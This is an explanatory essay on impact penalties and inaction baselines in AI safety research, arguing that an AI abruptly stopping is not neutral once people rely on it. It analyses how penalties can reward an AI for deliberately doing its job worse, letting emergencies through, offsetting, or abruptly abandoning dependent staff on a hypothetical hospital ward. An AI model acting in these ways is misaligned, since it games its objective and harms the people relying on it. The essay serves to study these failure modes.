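# Why AI inaction is not neutral once people depend on the AI

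## How an impact penalty decides what counts as doing nothing

An impact penalty reduces an AI system's reward in proportion to how far its behaviour moves the world from a reference state, called the baseline. AI safety researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The penalty is meant to discourage the agent from making changes that its task does not require. In most versions, the baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing. That seems natural for a robot that fetches boxes, but less so for a system that people have arranged their work around.

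In this literature, a side effect is a disruption that the task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose designers reward it only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

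Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers build an agent for a particular task, so they can anticipate most of what belongs in the task part, but the environment part has to cover everything else that might happen. A penalty on change is a rough substitute for the environment part. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better.

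### The penalty and how it measures change

Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most of the proposals. In slightly simplified notation it is:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, R_spec(s) is the reward the designer specified for that state, and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the current state and the baseline as a number, and λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

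To illustrate with invented numbers, let each broken object count as one unit of deviation, and let the penalty weight λ be 10. A robot that could save 2 points' worth of time by walking through a vase would lose 10 points for breaking it, so it walks around the vase. A robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette loses 30 for breaking three eggs, which leaves a gain of 20, so it makes the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use these two cases in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much the designer wanted it.

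If λ is too low, the side effects come back, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. Designers often start with a high value and reduce it until the agent begins to work, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, also cap the task reward, so that an agent cannot offset an enormous impact with an enormous success.

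Counting broken objects is too crude for real use, and two deviation measures dominate the literature. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one of them, relative reachability, which measures how much harder it is to reach each possible state from the actual state than from the baseline state, averaged over all possible states. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage.

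*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could do on a set of other goals from the actual state and from the baseline state. If a robot wedges a crate into a corner, how well it could do on many of those goals changes, and the penalty is proportional to the total change.

In its original form, relative reachability penalizes only losses, so a robot that unlocks a storeroom and brings more states within reach incurs no penalty. Attainable utility penalizes gains as well as losses, so the same robot would incur a penalty. Turner and colleagues had a reason for this, connected with switching the agent off. Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can take either form.

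Both measures still require value judgements. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields a lot of oxygen. Exact relative reachability also requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is feasible only in toy worlds laid out on a grid of squares, where most of the early experiments took place. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing measures require an agent that can observe the state of its environment, which is not possible in open-ended settings.

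### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues use a small test world to compare baselines. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the designer rewards the robot for taking it off. Suppose the vase needs four steps to reach the end, and the robot lifts it off at step 2 and then stands still.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now had the agent done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at the present step, after having acted as it did until then. The three give these reference states:

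| Baseline | At step 2, when the robot lifts the vase | At step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Vase whole, at the start of the belt | Vase whole, at the start of the belt |
| Initial inaction | Vase whole, two squares along the belt | Vase broken at the end of the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Vase whole, two squares along the belt | Vase whole, off the belt |

The two inaction baselines agree at step 2 but differ afterward. By step 6, the vase is whole and beside the belt in both the real world and the stepwise baseline, so the deviation is zero. In the initial inaction baseline, the vase is broken, so the robot's world will differ from that baseline for as long as the vase survives. The starting state never changes, so a penalty based on it also covers changes that the belt or other people cause. This is the main reason researchers turned to inaction baselines.

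Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about how the world came to suit human purposes. Using the starting state assumes that the world was in good order when the agent arrived. Using initial inaction assumes that processes already under way would put things in order if the agent left them alone. Using stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. The stepwise reference state at step 500 therefore includes people as the agent's first 499 steps have left them.

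An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, because the actual state and the reference state are then the same. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites this property as a reason for using the baseline in its method, which counts only losses.

Both inaction baselines need an action that stands for doing nothing, called the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. On a grid of squares, the robot stays where it is. In other settings, somebody has to decide what the no-op is. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that for some systems it could be an empty string of text. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of software agents, allows a contract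 to identify the no-op, then looks for differences in things like ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that the choice is not trivial, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline should represent. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues intend it to represent what happens by default, and they state that this default need not be safe. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy.

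### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline replaces only the latest action with doing nothing, so a delayed harm can escape the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the agent lets go, the real vase is in the air and the vase in the reference state is still in the agent's grip, but both are whole. One step later, the agent has already let go in both versions, so doing nothing at that step would not stop the fall. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the reference state too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

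The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. At the moment of release, the agent's model of the world produces two rollouts. The vase falls and breaks in the rollout from the actual state but stays whole in the rollout from the reference state. The agent is penalized for the difference immediately, before anything has broken. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, add up the comparison over all later steps, giving each step less weight than the one before it, so that the penalty includes every delayed effect.

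Rollouts do not solve every problem. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline for this reason.

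Lindner and colleagues object instead to the assumption that the agent takes one action and then never acts again. An agent considering a jump, for example, cannot include the landing in its rollout. For any task that takes many steps, the rollout predicts what happens if the agent stops partway.

### Never deployed, or present and idle

"The AI does nothing" can describe two different worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein mean a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To make this possible, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it did not. Later work mostly replaced this with a world in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step. Vika treats the two as analogous, and the difference matters little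 in a grid world, where nobody is watching the robot.

Lindner and colleagues observe in a footnote that the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. Suppose a clinic installs an AI to track repeat prescriptions, but the AI sits idle. The receptionist may put away the card index she would otherwise have kept using, assuming the software is doing the work, and patients then miss prescriptions they would have received without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein saw a version of this problem and propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. Any visible impact then comes from its decisions rather than its existence. They concede that if the signal to switch the AI on failed, people would probably just try again.

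*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses one set of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take and a separate set for a world without the agent. The baseline is the value people obtain in the world without the agent, and performance below that baseline counts as detrimental.

### Dependence and the cost of stopping

Now suppose the clinic's AI has worked well for two years. The clinic used to miss 5 prescriptions a month with its card index, and it misses 1 with the AI. But the index has gone out of date and the receptionist who understood it has left, so if the AI stopped tonight, the clinic would miss 20 in the coming month.

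The clinic depends on the AI because people have adapted to it and would now do worse if it stopped than if it had never been deployed. The harm from stopping is the difference between those two outcomes. If the AI stopped now, the clinic would miss 20 prescriptions in the first month. It would have missed 5 if it had never had the AI, so the harm is 15 missed prescriptions. The clinic would miss 19 more than if the AI kept running, but 4 of those reflect a benefit it didn't have before the AI came, and losing a benefit is not enough for dependence. If the staff had kept the index up to date, the clinic would go back to missing 5 when the AI stopped, and the harm from stopping would be zero.

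The harm also depends on how the AI stops. It can stop abruptly, without warning or transferring the task, or it can hand the task back to people in an orderly way, with notice, information and time to prepare. In an orderly handback, the clinic might get a month's warning and a current list of patients, and a new receptionist might work alongside the AI for a few weeks. The clinic would then perhaps miss 7 prescriptions in the first month instead of 20.

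The impact-penalty literature has no settled terms for people's dependence on an AI. Naiff and Goel come close to describing it when they warn against reversing changes an AI made long ago, because people may since have made decisions based on them.

On the night the clinic's AI stops, the stepwise reference state is a clinic with no index and an AI that does nothing, which is exactly what stopping produces. Another possible reference state is a world in which the clinic never had the AI, where there are 15 fewer missed prescriptions. This leaves open whether stopping has an impact and, if so, which reference state the AI's designers should measure it against.

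## The case for treating inaction as zero impact

Under the stepwise baseline, stopping the clinic's AI counts as having no impact. The researchers who developed inaction baselines were thinking about robots and conveyor belts, and they had practical reasons for such a rule. One is that the world keeps changing whether or not an AI acts, and a penalty should not count all of those changes against the AI.

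### Changes the AI did not cause

Suppose a doctor at the clinic takes a patient off a drug. The clinic's records now differ from those on the AI's first day, so under a starting-state baseline the AI loses reward and can regain it by restoring the prescription. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Inaction baselines remove the incentive because the doctor would have stopped the drug without the AI too. The change therefore appears in both the reference state and the real world, and the AI loses no reward for it.

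Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a small grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, so only the penalty could give it a reason to touch the dish.

Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so agents with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt. This happened with both relative reachability and attainable utility, and none of the eight penalty weights tested, from 0.1 to 300, prevented it. Agents with either inaction baseline nearly always left the person's meal alone.

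The vase on the conveyor belt tests for a different fault, offsetting, in which an agent undoes what it was rewarded for to reduce a penalty. The agent earns 50 points, once, for taking the vase off the belt. Under initial inaction, the rescued vase then counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 of the episode's 20 steps are left. An agent that stands still loses 15 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, it keeps its 50 points and avoids most of the penalty. The clinic's AI would be offsetting if it renewed a prescription, collected its reward and then cancelled the renewal because the patient would not have had the drug in a world without the AI.

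For relative reachability and attainable utility, the results were:

| Baseline | Did the agent take the sushi? | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction | No | Yes, with most versions of the measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The clear exception in the middle row was a version of relative reachability that penalizes only losses of reachability and ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure doesn't penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

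Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. In one of their tests, the agent was supposed to let a moving pallet reach a person, but an agent with the starting-state baseline blocked it. In another, agents with the initial inaction baseline rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. The version with the stepwise baseline and a symmetric measure passed all five tests. In July 2020, Vika wrote that researchers considered the stepwise baseline the best choice because it led to neither interference nor offsetting.

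These experiments are old, and they were small even for their time. The agents learned a table of values for a handful of squares, and Krakovna and colleagues gave theirs perfect knowledge of what would happen if they did nothing. They also chose each penalty's weight using a performance score hidden from the agent, so the results show every baseline at its best. We can't use these results to predict how a large modern system would behave, but they show which behaviour each penalty rewards, and that follows from the arithmetic whatever the system's size.

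The vase result is weaker evidence than the sushi result, because it depends on how the designer rewards the task. Vika later proposed giving the agent a point for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. An agent that broke the vase would then lose the points it could have earned later. This reward makes the initial inaction baseline usable again, so the argument over offsetting is about which form of inaction to use.

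### A default that needs no list of values

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with goals that sound harmless, such as filtering the spam from an email account. A very powerful AI could achieve that by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid this, but a more powerful AI can affect more things, so the list of prohibitions has to keep growing. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather limit how much the AI changes overall, which should make many unsafe goals safe without a complete list of prohibitions.

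Limiting change requires a reference state, and a designer can specify inaction as that state without deciding whether its results are good. In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi questioned this approach. The baseline is what should happen in some of the post's examples, but in others it is clearly what should not, as when a car will hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. He asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline itself.

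Vika replied that a baseline is meant to indicate what happens by default and to filter out effects the agent did not cause. (Whether an agent can cause a death by staying idle is a separate dispute.) Specifying what should happen usually requires people to supply information about each environment, and impact measures try to do without that information. Alexander Turner made the same point in the thread by asking how you would know what should happen.

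On this view, using inaction as the baseline for measuring an AI's impact doesn't imply that the AI should do nothing. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish the baseline in this literature, which is a reference point for measuring impact, from a level of value against which to judge performance.

Some evidence suggests that this can work with very little information about human values. Turner and colleagues generated the other goals in their attainable utility measure at random, so none was designed to protect vases, crates or people. They normally used 30 such goals, but five were enough. They think this works because serious damage interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, is a problem for every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

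Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of human values an impact measure needs. Stuart Armstrong argued in the same thread that a measure must include an understanding of what it is measuring, because a dead pedestrian is a disaster and a pigeon flying off the road is not. Vika thought the existing measures could distinguish the two, since killing the pedestrian removes far more options. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, asked whether counting lost options could reproduce how people weigh human lives against those of cats and pigeons. Vika then agreed that impact measures probably need some knowledge of human preferences, though an AI might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner also thought that choices between cats and pigeons would require such knowledge.

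These concessions are about the deviation measure. Designers may need human values to decide how much a difference matters, but nobody in that exchange needed those values to say what would happen if the AI did nothing. Inaction keeps this advantage only while designers use it purely as a description.

### A way to stop that costs nothing

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly because an idle agent incurs no penalty under it. Their formula shows how far this guarantee extends:

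Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the no-op. The sum runs over all the other goals. If the agent chooses the no-op, a is ∅ and every difference is zero, regardless of the set of goals, the penalty weight, or what the agent did earlier.

The other baselines do not guarantee a zero penalty for inaction. In Sushi, an idle agent with the starting-state baseline is penalized as soon as the person eats. Under the initial inaction baseline, only an agent that has never acted is guaranteed a zero penalty.

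Designers do not know the right penalty weight, λ, in advance, so it is useful for the agent to be able to stop without penalty. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the other goals. In their tests, reaching the goal square ends the episode, so the agent loses all of that ability and the scaled penalty is exactly λ. The goal is worth 1 point, so the agent nets 1 − λ by reaching it. At their usual setting of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing, so it finishes. At 1.5, it would lose 0.5, so it never reaches the goal.

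Because inaction carries no penalty, a designer who sets λ, the weight on the impact penalty, too high gets an agent that is useless but harmless, at least in a grid world. If impact were measured from the starting state instead, the same mistake would give the agent a stronger reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. Giving inaction zero penalty also affects whether an agent will accept being switched off, although that depends partly on how the agent's deviation from the baseline is measured.

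Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a reference state that did not include the AI. They point out that everything anyone does or fails to do has some physical effect, so no AI can have literally zero impact, and low impact has to mean low compared with something. The most natural comparison, they say, is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. They simply assume that an AI nobody turned on has very little impact.

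X is the event that the start signal gets through the unreliable wire, and ¬X that it does not. The designers can still make X almost certain, because the probability of a future given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is.

One of their proposed penalties describes each possible world w by a long list of measurements, V_w. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they expect to need millions or billions of such variables. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

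R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

If a list has a probability of 0.30 with the AI on and 0.28 with it off, that list contributes a difference of 0.02. An AI that takes over the world would shift a great many of the measurements, so it could hardly keep the differences small.

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because small accidents can have large consequences. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides a very close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted the change in the result from the fact that the AI was on.

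A baseline in which the AI never acted stays free of its influence, whereas the stepwise baseline includes whatever the AI has already done. But under the first baseline, an AI that has been active for years cannot bring its penalty to zero just by stopping.

### The assumption behind the baseline

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, from 2025, still uses the stepwise form, in a grid world based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats in its way, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one.

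In the simplest layout with a trapped person, an agent trained on the task reward alone smashed the vat as a shortcut, which freed the person in 98.7% of the final training episodes. When the researchers added a penalty for losses relative to doing nothing (the no-op), the agent went around the vat and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. They then added a reward for improving the person's situation, also relative to the no-op, and the rate rose to 99.8%.

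Someone who defends inaction baselines can accept all of these numbers. The penalty was meant to protect the vats, and it did. The designers also wanted people rescued, so they had to put that into the reward. But the middle result shows that zero impact can include leaving a person in a vat, since the agent incurred no penalty for it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines doing nothing unusually explicitly. It ranks five objectives, from deferring to people down to performing the task, and the fourth is a limit on impact that extends attainable utility. In the basic, single-step version, the no-op is a symbol in the calculation rather than an action the agent can take, and by definition it leaves the world exactly as it was.

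Nayebi also proves that, on average, people do not end up below a neutral level of zero. The proof relies on a condition called caution, which the AI researchers Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt formulated. This condition requires that shutting the AI down at the outset would leave people at zero or better on average. Nayebi assumes the setting meets it by design.

The informal arguments for inaction similarly assume that the world will be acceptable without the AI's next action. It is reasonable to ignore whatever would have happened anyway, and to leave human values out of the baseline, if people can live with the default outcome. Letting the AI stop without penalty protects people only if they are safe once it has stopped.

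## The case that stopping is not neutral once people rely on the AI

People change how they work when an AI takes over part of the job, so an outcome they could live with on its first day may be unacceptable two years later. Published objections to inaction baselines come close to this point, mostly in short passages about cars. Extended to people's reliance on an AI, they give the following argument:

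1. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an AI that stops now incurs no penalty, whatever happens next.
2. When an AI does a job reliably, people adapt to it. They may drop their backups, lose practice or move staff elsewhere.
3. Once people have adapted far enough, an abrupt stop leaves them worse off than if they had never had the AI.
4. An impact penalty ought to discourage an AI from leaving people worse off than if they had never had it, at least when it could easily avoid doing so.
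5. So once people depend on an AI, the stepwise baseline gives zero penalty to something that the penalty ought to discourage.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of the baseline, whichever deviation measure is used. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and will be true of only some deployments. A defender of the baseline is most likely to reject premise 4. If, as Vika holds, a baseline is meant to filter out effects that the AI did not cause, then someone who thinks the AI does not cause the losses after a shutdown will say that the penalty should ignore them.

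A further objection applies if the deviation measure is symmetric, meaning it counts gains as well as losses. Such a measure penalizes an AI that carries on safely, because carrying on prevents the harm that stopping would cause.

None of this implies that an AI must carry on forever, or that people should be unable to stop it. Whether an AI may stop is a separate question from how much harm stopping would do. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models makes a similar distinction, although it is discussing refusal rather than reliance. It says that refusing is always compatible with the short list of things Claude must never do, but that overcautious refusal has serious downsides. An impact penalty with a stepwise baseline assigns a penalty of zero to inaction.

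### The published versions are about physical control

Lindner and colleagues make the most direct objection. They argue that doing nothing can be disastrous in a task that needs continuous control, though they accept that it is a safe policy for a cleaning robot. If the AI driving a car on a highway does nothing, for example, the car will probably crash. This is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because its reference state at every moment of the journey is a moving car with nobody driving it.

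Initial inaction is safer when the car starts parked, as it normally would, because an AI that never acts leaves it there. But if the AI takes over from a human driver at speed, the car is already moving in the AI's first state, so a world in which the AI has done nothing since the start also contains a crash. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a safe baseline before they can use impact penalties for this kind of task, and they call finding one an open problem.

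Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, so an AI that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty for it. If the default outcome is bad enough, it hides all the smaller harms. Naiff and Goel use the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, then extend the point to any task that takes a series of actions and is harmful to interrupt suddenly, though they give no examples besides driving.

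In these cases the danger comes from the road, but in an example from Vika's post the agent creates it. The agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B, and a pedestrian is crossing between them at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes, so the no-op means driving on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching B is worth 30 points and hitting the pedestrian counts as 10 points of deviation, ignoring the movement of the car itself.

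At A, the agent compares accelerating with staying put. If it accelerates and then does nothing, the car will hit the pedestrian, so under the inaction rollout the agent loses 10 points as soon as it pulls away, whether or not the car ever hits anybody. When the car approaches the light, the reference state is a car that rolls on into the pedestrian. Driving on matches that state exactly, so the agent loses no more points and reaches B with 20. If it brakes, the pedestrian is unhurt, but a symmetric measure counts this as another 10 points of deviation, and the agent finishes with 10. A loss-only measure would remove the penalty for braking but would still give the agent no reason to brake.

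Under initial inaction, the reference state has the car parked at A and the pedestrian unhurt. The agent loses 10 points for running the light and none for stopping, so it stops, waits and then drives on.

Vika explains that braking is a form of offsetting because it undoes the acceleration. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the useful ones. Stuart Armstrong commented that this shows that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. The agent is penalized in advance for a harm and afterward has no reason to prevent it.

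Early test environments were poorly suited to finding problems caused by inaction. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) present small environments for testing safe behaviour, and they state that an agent that does nothing is safe in all of them. One environment is a warehouse where the agent has to pass through a corridor, and half the time it is interrupted there because it might otherwise collide with workers. An interrupted agent stays in the corridor until the episode ends and loses a point per step, but nobody in the warehouse needs it to arrive, so nothing else happens.

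### How dependence differs from momentum

Most of the published examples involve vehicles, including one by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in which all drivers stop driving. If an AI stops controlling a moving car, the damage comes from the car's motion, but if it stops helping people who depend on it, the damage comes from what they have stopped doing for themselves. This difference changes the problem of designing a penalty.

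The danger of an AI stopping grows as people come to rely on it. A car at highway speed is as dangerous to abandon in the first minute as in the hundredth. But on the day a hospital installs a monitoring AI, the nurses still have their old routine, and the AI could stop that night without much trouble. Stopping becomes dangerous over the following months as the nurses lose that routine, even if nobody changes the software. A designer who checks before deployment whether the AI can safely do nothing will get an answer that is correct at the time but later becomes false.

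A driving AI can usually deal with the danger of stopping by pulling over on its own. An AI that monitors patients can give notice and hand over its records, but it needs the nurses' help to get them back in practice.

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a related problem, in which an AI told to paint a car pink builds tiny self-replicating machines to do the painting. A shutdown button would stop the AI but might leave the machines running. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes shutting down from aborting. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that one instruction makes them all destroy themselves, leaving as little net impact as possible. The AI has to plan this low-impact exit from the start, because it may be too late to arrange one when somebody presses the button. Dependence makes such an exit harder to arrange, because the AI doesn't have the control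 over a nurse who has taken a job on another ward that it has over its own machines.

Finally, the AI needs different knowledge in each case. It can predict a crash from the car's speed and the shape of the road, but to predict what will happen on a ward after it stops, it has to know whether the nurses still do their rounds.

### A worked example: the night ward

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to watch patients' vital signs at night and call a nurse in an emergency. The figures here are invented. Staff would miss 2 emergencies a night if the hospital had never deployed the AI, and they miss 1 while it runs. But the hospital has cut its night rounds since the AI arrived, so if the AI stopped abruptly, staff would miss 6. If it handed the work back with notice, and the hospital had time to restore some of the rounds, they would miss 3.

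An abrupt stop therefore causes 6 − 2 = 4 extra missed emergencies a night, and a handback causes 3 − 2 = 1.

With a penalty weight of 1, a symmetric measure deducts one point for each missed emergency above or below the baseline, and each step is one night. The stepwise baseline is a night on which the AI has just stopped, with 6 missed emergencies. If the AI keeps running, there is 1 missed emergency, so the penalty is |1 − 6| = 5 points. If it stops abruptly, the penalty is |6 − 6| = 0. The initial inaction baseline is a ward that never had the AI, with 2 missed emergencies. Under that baseline, the penalty is |1 − 2| = 1 point for continuing and |6 − 2| = 4 points for stopping.

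A loss-only measure subtracts points only when staff miss more emergencies than in the reference state. The table gives the penalty for each course of action under both measures, including two in which the AI stays on duty but does the job worse than it could.

| What the AI does | Missed per night | Stepwise, symmetric | Stepwise, loss-only | Initial, symmetric | Initial, loss-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
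| Keeps running properly | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps running, lets one extra emergency through | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands back in an orderly way | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps running, but badly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stops abruptly | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With the stepwise baseline and a symmetric measure, the penalties are backwards, because the AI loses more points when the staff miss fewer emergencies. It can cut its penalty from 5 to 1 by staying on duty and working badly.

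The AI's choice also depends on its task reward. Suppose it earns 10 points for each night on duty, the penalty weight is now 3, and it can either do the job properly or stop. In the first week, staff would miss 2 emergencies without it and 1 with it, so the penalty is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and the AI nets 7 points each night. As the night rounds lapse, staff would miss more emergencies without the AI, so the penalty for continuing rises. When they would miss 4, the penalty is 9 and the AI still nets 1 point. When they would miss 5, the penalty is 12, and the AI would lose 2 points by working and nothing by stopping. It therefore stops once the staff can no longer manage without it.

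Setting the penalty weight too high makes an agent useless, which does no harm in a grid world but does on the ward.

Shorter steps would not change this. If emergencies were spread evenly over a ten-hour night, an AI with hourly steps and a penalty weight of 1 would lose half a point an hour, which still adds up to 5 points a night. Inaction rollouts do not help either, because the AI would be comparing "work tonight, then stop" with "stop tonight". In both predictions, the ward is without the AI from tomorrow onward, so the difference is still tonight's 5 emergencies.

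The loss-only measure solves half of the problem. Missing 1 emergency instead of 6 is a gain, so the AI can keep running without penalty. But the penalty is zero for every option in the column. As in the spilled coffee example, the reference ward misses 6 emergencies, so an AI that lets 5 through incurs no penalty. An orderly handback and an abrupt stop also incur none, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to prefer the handback. If every extra step slightly reduces the reward, as it does by default in the environments of Leike and colleagues, the AI will prefer the abrupt stop because it is quicker.

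These results show how the penalties behave if people depend on the AI this much. They don't show how often hospitals or anyone else would lose this much when a system stops. A smaller gap would shrink the numbers in the symmetric column, but the zero for stopping would not change.

### What initial inaction fixes, and what it leaves

The initial inaction baseline penalizes the abrupt stop most, whichever measure the designer chooses. It can do this because the ward it uses for comparison never cut the night rounds. On this point, it meets the argument's requirement for a penalty.

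The inaction baseline has a different fault when the measure is symmetric, meaning that it penalizes improvements as well as losses. Without the AI, staff would miss 2 emergencies. If the AI runs properly, they miss 1 and it loses 1 point. If it lets one extra emergency through, they miss 2 and it loses nothing. With 10 points for being on duty and a penalty weight of 1, the AI would score 9 for the better night and 10 for the worse one. Leike and colleagues warned about this kind of result, describing the inaction baseline as intuitive and easy to specify, but problematic when the default outcome (the state the world would have reached if nobody had deployed the agent) is undesirable. The agent may then avoid its objective, or achieve it and afterward restore the bad default. A loss-only measure removes the incentive to let the extra emergency through, though the penalty still treats 1 and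 2 missed emergencies alike.

A more serious problem appears when the deviation measure covers more than missed emergencies. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent which has already had a large impact has an incentive to reverse its actions as far as it can, regardless of the harm this may do. Suppose the AI's arrival led to eight changes in the ward's rotas, equipment and procedures, and a symmetric measure counts each one as a unit. If the AI keeps running, it loses 9 points, 8 for those changes and 1 for the emergency that staff no longer miss. Now suppose it reverses all eight changes overnight. The staff have half forgotten the old procedures and miss 4 emergencies, 2 more than in the reference ward. The AI now loses only 2 points, but the ward misses 3 more emergencies a night than if the AI had kept running.

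A measure that counted only missed emergencies would discourage that reversal. But somebody would have to build it specifically for this ward, and impact penalties were meant to make that kind of work unnecessary.

Naiff and Goel give two ways for an agent to get into this position. Another incentive may have outweighed the penalty when the agent acted, or the agent may not yet have been trying to keep its impact low. The second could easily happen. If the hospital added an impact penalty to a system it had already used for two years, the AI would start its first night under the penalty with two years of changes to reverse.

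The protection against abrupt stops also depends on when the baseline begins. Suppose the hospital removes the AI and installs another supplier's product in its place. In a world where nobody deploys the second AI, the ward has neither the old system nor the old night rounds, so staff miss 6 emergencies. That is now the initial inaction baseline, and the second AI can stop abruptly without penalty. Its position is that of the AI that takes the wheel of a moving car. (If the hospital would otherwise have kept the first AI, the reference figure would be 1. Somebody has to decide which alternative to use.)

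The same issue arises for the no-agent baseline that Marklund and colleagues use to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. The baseline starts from what they call the contemporary state, which is the state of the environment when the agent becomes available. For the second AI, that is a ward that already depends on monitoring. If missed emergencies were all that mattered and the alternative was no AI, a replacement that let staff miss 5 a night would count as beneficial, even though staff missed fewer before any AI arrived.

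Some proposals try to make initial inaction more practical by using a later starting point. Vika suggested restarting the baseline each time the agent receives a task reward, if the designer cannot write a reward that discourages harmful offsetting. She assumed that rewards would be rare. The ward's AI earns one every night, so its baseline would restart each morning from a ward that already depends on it, and the reference figure would return to 6. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise that restarts the baseline at the start of each planning period. This would have the same effect if the period were much shorter than the months staff take to adapt.

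An AI can also misjudge the penalty for stopping. If it wrongly assumes that nurses still do their old rounds, it will predict 2 missed emergencies after an abrupt stop, the same number as in the reference ward, and expect no penalty. Some deviation measures will also fail to register the harm. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner noted that attainable utility would not detect a broken vase on the other side of the planet. Missed emergencies count under that measure only if they affect the agent's ability to pursue its other goals.

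### Which penalties the argument defeats

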